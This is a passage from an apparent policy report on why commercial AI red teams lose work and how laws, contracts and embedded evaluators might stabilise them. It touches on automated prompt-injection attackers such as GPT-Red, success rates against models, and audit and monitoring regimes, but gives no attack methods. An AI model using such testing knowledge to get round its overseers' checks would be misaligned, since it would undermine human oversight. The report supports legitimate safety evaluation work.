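The evidence is stronger on how workers were treated when their work ended, since the same difference appears at several companies. Contractors and agency workers tended to lose their access quickly and had to look for new work themselves, while OpenAI moved its specialists to new posts. It is unclear whether red teamers lose their jobs more often than other AI workers. Finding out would require a count of the red teams that labs and vendors had in, say, early 2025 and of how many still existed a year later,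 and no company has published one.

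## Why can a change of owner, client or priority end a red team so quickly?

A vendor's red team can lose most of its work within weeks if a lab moves or postpones its orders, even if nobody has decided that AI models need less testing. The vendor is then left paying people who have nothing to test. Six features of the business make this likely. Several were present at Scale AI in 2025, so we can't tell from that case how much each one matters on its own.

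### A few labs supply most of the money

A vendor that serves AI labs has few possible customers. Most vendors publish no accounts, but Innodata, an American company that prepares training data for AI developers and also sells red teaming, has to publish them because it is listed on Nasdaq.

Innodata reports that a single customer, which it doesn't name, supplied about 58% of its revenue in 2025, up from 48% in 2024. Total revenue for 2025 was $251.7 million, according to Innodata's *48% Full-Year Revenue Growth and Strong Q4 Results*, so this customer paid about $146 million and accounted for roughly four-fifths of the company's growth. Innodata doesn't report red teaming separately, so its red team may depend on this customer more or less than the rest of the company does.

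Scale's revenue was less concentrated. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) puts Google's spending at about $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024, or 17%. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also backing away, according to the same unnamed sources. A vendor can survive losing a customer that provides 17% of its revenue, but losing several customers in the same month is much harder.

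Depending heavily on one customer doesn't always end badly. Innodata became more dependent on its largest customer in a year when its revenue grew by 48%. According to an excerpt from its first-quarter earnings call on the investor site Stock Alarm, management expected that customer to spend more in 2026 but to account for a smaller share of revenue. Revenue from the other technology customers had grown 453% in a year, though presumably from a small base. Managers have good reason to reassure investors on this point, but if they are right, the company's growth is reducing its dependence on that customer.

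### An invented vendor with twenty testers

This example uses invented figures. A vendor employs twenty red teamers for 40 hours a week each and bills all 800 hours to labs at $70 an hour. Each hour costs the vendor $45 in wages, payroll taxes and benefits. The vendor takes in $56,000 a week and pays out $36,000, leaving $20,000 for managers, software and profit.

Then a client that buys 40% of the hours leaves. The vendor can now bill only 480 hours a week, worth $33,600, but still pays its testers $36,000, so it loses $2,400. If it dismisses the eight testers who no longer have work, its costs fall to $21,600 and it has a margin of $12,000.

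The vendor could dismiss two people, keep the other six idle and still come out $1,200 ahead each week. But that wouldn't cover its managers and software for long, so it would probably keep the six only if it expected a new client soon.

The vendor keeps $25 of every $70 it bills, so with everyone still on the payroll, it can lose up to about 36% of its billed hours before payroll exceeds its revenue. If it lost a client that made up as much of its business as Google did of Scale's, it would still have $10,480 a week left after payroll, but losing one with as large a share as Innodata's main customer would leave it $12,480 a week short.

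Now suppose the departing client had signed a contract to pay for its 320 hours a week for at least six months, whether or not it used them. If it loses interest after two months, it still owes $22,400 a week for about 17 weeks, or roughly $380,000. The vendor can keep all twenty people and earn the same $20,000 a week as before while it looks for a new client.

| Situation | Weekly income | Weekly cost of testers | Weekly margin |
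| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All clients present, twenty testers | $56,000 | $36,000 | $20,000 |
| Client leaves, twenty testers | $33,600 | $36,000 | −$2,400 |
| Client leaves, twelve testers | $33,600 | $21,600 | $12,000 |
| Client leaves but must keep paying, twenty testers | $56,000 | $36,000 | $20,000 |
| Client leaves but must keep paying, twelve testers | $56,000 | $21,600 | $34,400 |

The commitment protects the vendor better than it protects the testers. Dismissing eight people saves $14,400 a week whether or not the client has to keep paying, so a vendor that cared only about the next four months would dismiss them and take the $34,400. With the commitment, the vendor doesn't need to dismiss people quickly, but it must still think they are worth keeping. If the client leaves on the last day of the six months, the vendor is back to losing $2,400 a week.

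### A rival buys into the vendor

A lab that hires outside red teamers has to show them models it hasn't released, which is why Meta's stake in Scale worried its rivals. None of the five people who described these worries to Reuters claimed that Meta had received a rival's data.

A lab may leave a vendor without proof of a leak, because it can't see what the vendor's owners and managers tell each other, and a confidentiality clause mostly helps after a competitor has learned the secret. The vendor can promise to keep clients' data separate, as Scale did, but it can't easily prove that it has. Moving the work is also fairly cheap. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* cites a description of data labelling by Handshake, a competitor of Scale, as a commodity service with low switching costs.

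Scale's customers may have been ready to leave before the Meta deal. Three of Reuters' sources said that Google had been trying to spread its data work among more suppliers for over a year, and according to Metz, OpenAI was already looking for more specialised data than Scale could provide. In the week of the deal, Google went from reducing its dependence on Scale to planning to leave all its main contracts with the company. The change of owner therefore explains the speed of the departures better than it explains why customers wanted alternatives. However, the sources were talking about training data, and red teaming may have gone differently.

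### Labs buy the work by the project

A lab needs many testers when it has a new model to release and fewer afterwards. Innodata's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026) warns investors that its data business relies on project work under contracts that are "primarily at-will", so customers can reduce, delay or cancel projects. It also warns that the company may be unable to replace the projects it loses. American companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the warning confirms that customers have the right to cancel but doesn't show how often they do.

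Red teaming comes in bursts when it is done late. The red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed in China mostly started work after developers had built the product, and a tester who arrives that late may have no role once the product is on sale.

The client's priorities also affect how much testing it wants. A red teamer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her employer put shareholders first and aimed to be the second-least compliant company on AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst one. A company with that aim will stop paying for tests once it is safe enough to avoid attention. She also thought that market leaders were able to care about security, while companies trying to catch up cared mainly about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users. If she is right, a client may cut its testing because a competitor has overtaken it, and the vendor can do nothing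 to prevent that.

The gaps between projects may be getting shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 by mid-July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A vendor that tested all three would have had little time without work, and a vendor with several labs as clients might have had none. Innodata says that companies increasingly treat red teaming as a condition for releasing a product and need to keep evaluating models as they change. Innodata has an interest in saying this because it sells these services, but the pace of releases supports the claim. Steady demand across the industry doesn't protect a team whose only client skips a release or hires someone else.

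### Dismissing people is cheap

When a vendor gets its testers through an agency, each company can end its own contract without giving the testers a reason. If the lab cancels an order, the vendor can end the placements and have the agency tell the testers by email. Testers can lose their work this way even if nobody thinks they did anything wrong.

Severance terms determine how soon the invented vendor saves money by dismissing its eight idle testers, who cost it $14,400 a week to keep. If it owes them four weeks' pay on dismissal, as Scale offered its Dallas contractors, dismissing them costs $57,600 at the full hourly cost, so the vendor saves money only if the gap in work lasts longer than four weeks. If it had to pay them for two months, as Scale paid its dismissed employees, the gap would have to last about two months. With no severance pay, the vendor saves money from the first day,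 minus whatever it later spends on finding and training replacements.

On a work platform, the vendor doesn't have to dismiss anyone. If the twenty testers were independent contractors paid $45 for each hour they worked, the client's departure would immediately leave the vendor with a margin of $12,000. The contractors would find fewer tasks on the website. This makes it hard for outsiders to notice when a platform's red team has shrunk.

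Layered contracts can't be the whole explanation, because companies also dismiss permanent staff quickly. Scale laid off about 200 employees in one morning in July 2025, and Meta dismissed about 600 people from its AI division that October. Agencies and platforms make dismissal cheaper and make it less clear which company is responsible, but a company that wants to close a team will often do it even when the members are permanent staff. Agencies also charge fees, so a client with steady work might save money by employing the testers itself.

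### Clients and knowledge follow a few people

A red team may have only one or two people whom the client's security staff know and trust. These people understand what the client worries about, bring in the next engagement and train the newer testers. When they leave, the rest of the team may still be able to do the work but have trouble selling it.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Scale's red team leader left for OpenAI before Scale dismissed the twelve contractors. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with a few employees, and Metz wrote that others were likely to follow him. Virtue AI's other customers probably lost a supplier when Meta hired the firm's founders. Ren and colleagues cite research finding that reorganisations disrupt institutional memory and important relationships in responsible-AI teams.

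No lab has publicly said that it moved its red teaming because a particular person left. The customers who left Scale seem to have gone mainly to competing vendors, not to wherever Scale's managers went. Lost orders could also cause departures rather than result from them, since a leader who sees orders falling has a good reason to look for another job. A firm whose knowledge is in its software should be less exposed to departures. Irregular, for example, would still have its private test suites if a senior tester left.

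### Software or experts can replace the testers

In 2024 OpenAI still used automated red teaming as a supplement to human testers. Ahmad and colleagues expected automation to free people for the most valuable testing and reduce the time they spent reading unpleasant material.

Since then, software has done better than people in most published comparisons. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. On some problems that called for creative reasoning, people working by hand were about five times faster when they succeeded. Only 5.2% of the participants, about 87 people, used automation, and they may already have been the most skilled. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, an AI-testing company,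 so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

Later systems can do more without a person directing each step. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a benchmark of 70 challenges on which leading models solved up to 61% on their own and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on difficult tasks.

The widest gap between software and human red teamers comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. In a test of prompt injection against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red teamers in 13%. OpenAI designed and ran this comparison, and its announcement doesn't say how many attempts each side made. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that all such comparisons are hard to interpret, because human skill varies widely in open contests and software usually gets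 many more attempts.

GPT-Red is a particular problem for vendors because OpenAI keeps it internal and few of them could afford to train their own. OpenAI used as much computing power to train it as for some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red's attacks also make the remaining human work harder. OpenAI used them to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, so a generalist who could find weaknesses in an older model may find none in this one.

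Even so, automation is a weak explanation for the cuts so far. Scale dismissed its red teamers in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI announced GPT-Red, and didn't mention software as a reason. Most of the red teamers in the study by Ren and colleagues didn't rely on automated tools. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over a long conversation and limited with images, and OpenAI says people will continue to cover both. OpenAI also plans to keep using outside testers.

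There are reasons to think that people will remain useful beyond these gaps. NIST argues that attackers constantly change their techniques, so competitions between human red teamers are a better guide to how a defence will hold up in practice. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that people and AI agents receive. It finds that people can use their judgment to turn a description of the situation into a strategy, while agents need someone to specify the methods in detail. Agents also use scores to steer their attacks, so someone has to decide what deserves a high score. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that in new subjects, experts have to supply the first examples before anyone can train a tool.

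Automated red teaming still needs people, but perhaps fewer of them. A vendor that once sold the time of twenty people may need only two or three to write instructions for an agent and check its best results.

Labs can also replace a team with people who cost more. OpenAI said it left Scale because it needed more specialised data, which suggests this kind of change. Reuters reported in 2025 that a single annotation, meaning one labelled or corrected example, could cost as much as $100.

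A lab can make this change without cutting its budget. In the invented example, the departing client spent $22,400 a week on 320 hours of testing, which was full-time work for eight people. At an invented expert rate of $200 an hour, the same money buys 112 hours, which is full-time work for fewer than three. The eight generalists lose their jobs, though the lab may get better tests of dangerous biology for its money.

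Ahmad and colleagues expect that judging a model's answers will take more and more knowledge, which supports this explanation, at least for dangerous capabilities. The explanation is less convincing for ordinary harms, because spotting harassment in a regional dialect, or advice that would hurt an anxious teenager, doesn't obviously require a doctorate. Scale was still advertising for managers of large red-teaming groups in 2026, so some clients presumably wanted many testers. Generalists may therefore lose work in only some kinds of testing.

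### The case for hiring testers only when a lab needs them

The best argument for flexible staffing is that a lab can test more heavily when testing matters most. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab releases two models a year and wants 800 hours of testing a week for the six weeks before each release. At $70 an hour, a vendor would charge $672,000 for the year. If the lab permanently employed the twenty people needed to do that work, at $45 an hour, it would pay about $1.87 million a year.

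For roughly the vendor's price, the lab could employ seven permanent testers. They would work 14,560 hours a year, compared with the vendor's 9,600, but in the weeks before a release they could provide only 280 hours a week instead of the vendor's 800. Hiring the vendor makes sense if permanent testers would mostly be waiting for a new model. If they could examine early versions while the lab still has time to change them, they may find more problems that the lab can fix.

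Outsiders who come and go may also be better at finding unexpected failures. One university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs related to that training and become less creative. A lab that uses the same people for years may find the failures it expects but miss others.

Work that leaves one vendor can also create jobs at another. After Meta's deal, Handshake's chief executive told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and the head of Labelbox, another competitor, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue from customers leaving Scale. Prolific, which also recruits people for AI work, said that several vendors benefited, according to Sacra. These companies had an interest in saying so, but it is plausible that most of the work moved elsewhere rather than ending. Brendan Foody of Mercor said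 that many labs wanted to hire their own data labellers for data security. If they hired red teamers too, some of the lost contract jobs might return as steadier ones.

But the workers don't necessarily move with the orders. Handshake was building a network of people with doctorates, so a generalist from Scale's red team might not have qualified. A worker who finds a place may still have to pass new tests and go several weeks without pay. Nobody has published what happened to the twelve people Scale dismissed.

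### What a new team has to learn again

When a lab moves its testing to a new vendor, even an equally good one, the hardest loss to replace is the old team's unwritten knowledge. An experienced red teamer may sense from a slightly odd refusal that a model is close to complying, or remember which promising ideas failed. Reports mostly record successful attacks, so knowledge of the failed ones is likely to be lost when the people who tried them leave.

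Repeatable tests survive these changes better, because the lab can keep running the testers' old prompts on later models. But the tests become less useful as models improve. By July 2026 OpenAI said that its latest models already scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to show further progress. A lab with many old attacks but nobody who can invent new ones will gradually learn less from its testing.

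Confidentiality makes the loss worse. Under OpenAI's published terms, an assessor's own findings can be confidential, so a tester who moves to a new vendor may not be allowed to use them there. The tester keeps their general skills, but the new team may have to rediscover weaknesses that the old one found months earlier. The lab could prevent much of this by giving the new team the old reports.

The vendor also loses the people it trained. The invented vendor saves $14,400 a week by dismissing eight testers, but if it wins a new client three months later, it has to recruit and train eight more, who will be slower at first. A vendor with many applicants may consider this a small cost, but a specialist firm may need months to find one suitable person, so replacing its testers could cost more than it saved.

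Labs and vendors haven't published how long a new red team takes to become as good as the one it replaced, or how many known weaknesses it misses in the meantime. A lab could find out fairly cheaply by giving a new team an older model with known weaknesses and counting how many the team finds each week.

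## What could make outside red teaming steadier?

In most places, no law requires labs to buy red teaming, so they can cancel their orders. A legal duty to keep buying outside tests would give vendors steadier demand, and some American states have begun to legislate on outside checks of AI. But these laws are mostly about audits, in which an outsider examines whether a company follows its own procedures, and an auditor can do that without attacking a model.

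### Illinois requires a yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The act covers companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, call the audit the act's most significant departure from similar laws in California and New York.

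The auditor reviews the developer's safety framework, a public document explaining how the developer handles catastrophic risks, and checks whether the developer has complied with it. The auditor's report must also assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. These provisions don't require the auditor to try a jailbreak or any other attack.

The act could still indirectly create some demand for red teaming. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and the developer must follow what it publishes. A lab that promises outside red teaming before every release would have to buy it, and the auditor should notice if it didn't. But a lab can write a vague promise, like the policy that offered outside testing only if the lab thought a release warranted it. It can also weaken a firm promise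 later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Any extra work would go mainly to specialists. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, serious crimes committed by a model without human oversight, or a model escaping control. Generalist red teamers spend much of their time testing for harassment, bias or bad advice to suicidal users, which fall outside this definition.

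The developer pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the results. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, so Meta could not hire Scale AI as its auditor while owning nearly half of Scale. This rule would still let Google or OpenAI hire Scale, but it wouldn't ease their worry about what Meta might learn.

Developers may also change auditors each year, so the act makes demand steady but doesn't guarantee work for any one auditor. According to Latham & Watkins, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

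### California regulates the auditors

California enacted two related laws in September 2026, and neither requires a lab to buy anything. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, which has the state designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks. The state has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. The first law expressly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations.

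A lab might hire an outside auditor to prepare for a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant evidence, though not as conclusive. How much business this creates will depend on how much weight courts give these audits.

The criteria could encourage vendors to find more clients. An assessor may charge market rates but must show that financial relationships don't affect its judgment, and it can't depend on the assessed company for its operations or management. A company that relies on one customer as heavily as Innodata does might struggle to satisfy the state if it wanted to assess that customer. Designated organisations must also report relevant changes in their funding, but only once a year, whereas Scale's clients began slowing their orders within weeks of Meta's investment.

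The second law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029 only registered auditors may offer or carry out certain audits, and they will pay an annual fee. People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state, and auditors may not retaliate against whistleblowing employees.

SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the phrase the same way, a firm that attacks models under an ordinary commercial contract won't have to register, and it won't gain any customers from the registry.

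### Europe requires adversarial testing

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers can use their own staff for this.

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's code of practice. Those that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early enough for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. If red-teaming firms keep closing or joining labs, developers will find it easier to claim the second exception, which will weaken demand for the testers who remain. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

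### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promise to monitor their models, give an internal team the power to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee supervise all of this.

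The outside party's job is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Attacking the controls would be a good way to assess them, but reading logs and interviewing staff might also satisfy this wording. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies promise to meet to develop standards, so they could still agree that an assessment must include attacks.

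The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Trump called the approach "self-policing". A lab that changed its priorities could reduce its outside testing without breaking any law.

The table compares the rules by what they would mean for a red-teaming firm.

| Rule | Binding on labs? | Requires adversarial testing? | Requires an outsider? | Who pays |
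| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois act | Yes, from 2028 | No | Yes, a yearly auditor | The developer |
| California SB 813 | No | No | No | The assessed company, if it chooses an assessment |
| California AB 1405 | No; it binds auditors from 2029 | No | No | Auditors, through fees |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No | The developer |
| EU code of practice | Only on developers that sign | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | The developer |
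| White House accord | No | Not specified | Yes, an auditor or evaluator | Not specified |

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made their own promises. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, still described OpenAI's plan as a promise in mid-October.

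On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The work includes red teaming, assessments of models' alignment and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.

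That averages $200 million a year from each company, more than the roughly $150 million Google reportedly spent on all of Scale's services in 2024. However, "expects to invest" is weaker than a contract, and neither company has said how much will go to red teaming. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. If it does, its testers will depend less on any one lab.

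The second arrangement began on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. The team has six members. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

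METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require removals only in a few narrow categories, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal is unjustified. The terms in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts are much stricter, requiring assessors to get written approval before publishing anything.

UA.News describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission. Those in the lowest, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio's published policy is not to let labs suppress unfavourable results, so a disagreement over publication could force one side to back down.

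Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains how Anthropic deals with the same fear that damaged Scale's business. Anthropic generally withholds details of model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it can share them for a strong enough reason. METR's team also works separately from METR researchers on other Anthropic projects, who can't see the team's work. A vendor with several labs as clients could copy both measures, but neither would help much if a rival lab bought the vendor.

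Embedded evaluators can keep working between releases, which removes one of the main reasons testers run out of work. They can also see models during training and remember what they tried on the previous model. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a lab can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

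The size of the evaluation team is another concern. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both could be right, since six people with good access may find serious problems and still miss most of the company's work.

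### Will the work go to large auditors?

Rules like these may favour large auditing and consulting firms over the small specialist teams that are best at breaking models. Illinois wants audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which accounting firms already know. California exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of AB 1405's reporting and independence requirements. The accounting firm EY has already published advice on the accord, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's first embedded partner was also a very large consultancy.

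Registration fees would also burden small firms more than large ones. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier draft of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover the lower figure and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 a year. That would be trivial for EY, but for a firm of twenty people it is about the cost of a junior employee. California may set much lower fees or charge by size.

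Concentration among testers would also recreate the problem of depending on a few companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. If three auditors served every lab, the labs would share those auditors' blind spots, and a lab that fell out with one would have few alternatives.

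One reply is that an audit and an attack are different jobs, and the laws allow for specialists. Illinois requires auditors to have employed or contracted with experts in frontier-model safety, so an accounting firm could hire a company like Irregular for the technical part. SB 813 counts universities and non-profits as possible auditors. The exempt accountants still answer to California's accountancy board, which must investigate complaints against them. Krell's objection to a six-person team also suggests that some of this work needs more people than a small firm has.

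This reply is convincing that specialist firms would survive, but less convincing that their work would be secure. A specialist firm working for an auditor would be one step further from the lab, and the auditor could replace it without asking the lab. But an auditor with ten clients could give the firm work from all ten. The outcome will probably depend on whether auditors need to have models attacked at all. If regulators accept a review of documents, accounting firms can do most of the work themselves.

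### Who else could pay?

Some testers can work without the labs' money. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although labs give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Donor funding protects METR's staff if a lab loses interest, as long as the donors keep giving.

Evaluators funded by donations can still face doubts about their independence. Critics of METR, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Small organisations also have to guard very sensitive information. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

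With a pooled fund, labs would not pay their testers directly. Anthropic currently pays Accenture directly, but it told reporters that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Tech Policy Press proposed a similar common fund.

Keeping a small team going would take a modest amount of money. In the invented example of a vendor with twenty testers, the departing client bought 320 hours a week at $70 an hour. A year of those hours would cost a fund about $1.16 million. If six labs shared the cost equally, each would pay about $194,000. The eight testers who work those hours would keep their jobs even if one lab skipped a release or changed its mind.

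But someone would have to decide which models the testers attack and who gets the contracts. If the labs controlled the fund, they might choose undemanding testers together instead of separately. A vendor whose main customer was the fund could also go out of business if the fund chose someone else. Separate contracts that end in different years would reduce that risk but make it slower to replace a poor tester.

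Governments can spread the cost even more widely, and the British and American institutes already test models before release. Their staff don't lose their jobs when a lab cancels a project. However, the labs control access, and governments change their priorities too. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. By late September, according to Crowell & Moring, the White House had apparently endorsed a lighter approach.

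Small firms may also find it hard to learn what the government wants. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported on an August meeting at which the White House and the largest AI companies tried to clear up confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models. The companies that attended can plan their testing around the answers, but a firm with ten employees can't train people for a standard it hasn't seen.

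Public and philanthropic money has so far gone mainly to research on catastrophic risks. It does little for the people who write thousands of ordinary attacks on a work platform, and they have the least secure jobs.

### What a contract could do

A minimum commitment from a lab is the simplest way to give a vendor time, but it is expensive if the testers have nothing to do. Suppose a lab needs the invented vendor's eight testers for six weeks before each of two releases. At the usual rate, those twelve weeks cost $268,800. If the lab also paid the $14,400 a week it costs the vendor to keep the testers for the other 40 weeks, its bill would be $844,800, about three times as much.

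Few labs would want to pay testers to sit idle. Keeping them on between releases would be a better deal if they spent the quiet weeks testing early versions of the next model, or if two labs with different release dates shared them. Anthropic's five-year plan with Accenture resembles a long commitment, unlike Innodata's mostly at-will contracts.

A clause on changes of ownership would address the problem Scale had in 2025. The obvious version lets a client leave if a competitor buys a stake in the vendor. This protects the client's secrets but makes a sudden loss of work more likely, because every client gains the right to leave on the same day.

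A version that protected testers would also require the vendor to warn its clients before the sale, so that they could agree on how to separate data or hand over the work. If a client left anyway, either the client or the new owner would pay for a notice period. Making the new owner pay is fairer, since it caused the problem and can usually afford to. At HireArt's advertised salary for a red teamer, half a year's pay for the twelve people Scale dismissed would have cost about $368,000, compared with the $14.3 billion Meta paid for its stake.

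More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, went further in a public letter on 18 September, which said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, and that evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to those companies. A lab could write the ownership rule into its contracts with vendors. The rule on other commercial ties would be harder to meet, especially for a consultancy like Accenture, which helps companies adopt AI and probably deals with several developers.

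A ban on lab ownership would also cost the founders of small firms money, because selling to a lab is one way they get rich. Such a rule would probably have blocked OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo if Promptfoo had been an official evaluator. The ban might deter some people from starting these firms.

### Terms for the testers

These measures guarantee nothing to agency workers or platform contractors unless the client makes payment conditional on the vendor keeping its testers.

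Labs could use their purchasing rules to require notice and severance for workers. Anthropic already puts wellness standards for crowd workers into its contracts with data platforms, so it could add four weeks' notice to those contracts. Scale and xAI promised some workers further pay, but made the promise only when letting them go. Workers who know the terms in advance can plan around them and may be more willing to leave another job for this work.

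The vendor would bear the cost first, then pass it on to the lab through higher prices. Vendors might respond by moving more work to platforms, which use contractors, who aren't employees and so have no notice period. Labs may also worry that courts would treat them as joint employers if they set the terms of agency workers' employment. A minimum standard that applied to every supplier, including platforms, would be harder to avoid.

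Employing testers directly would remove the agency and its separate contract. The lab or vendor would then have to find them useful work between releases, which is easier for a vendor with several clients than for a lab with one release schedule. A lab that hired all its testers would also lose the outside view it wanted. METR's team at Anthropic avoids this because its members work inside the lab for an outside employer.

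Red teamers could also organise to demand better terms. Pendse and colleagues propose a professional body, which would suit people who move between short engagements because members could keep their health cover between jobs. But in the United States, federal labour law protects collective bargaining by employees and not by independent contractors, and contractors who agree on prices together can break competition law.

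Workers also need enough savings to refuse bad terms, as Mercor's contractors found when they considered a boycott. If generalists formed a union, the client could move their work to another country or automate it. Specialists are harder to replace and so have more bargaining power, but they already get the best terms.

New whistleblower protections may also miss many testers. AB 1405 protects employees of registered auditors, and the Illinois act defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An agency red teamer who discovers that a lab has ignored a dangerous jailbreak may not fit either description. Lawmakers could fix this with a small amendment to protect anyone paid to test a model, whoever employs them.
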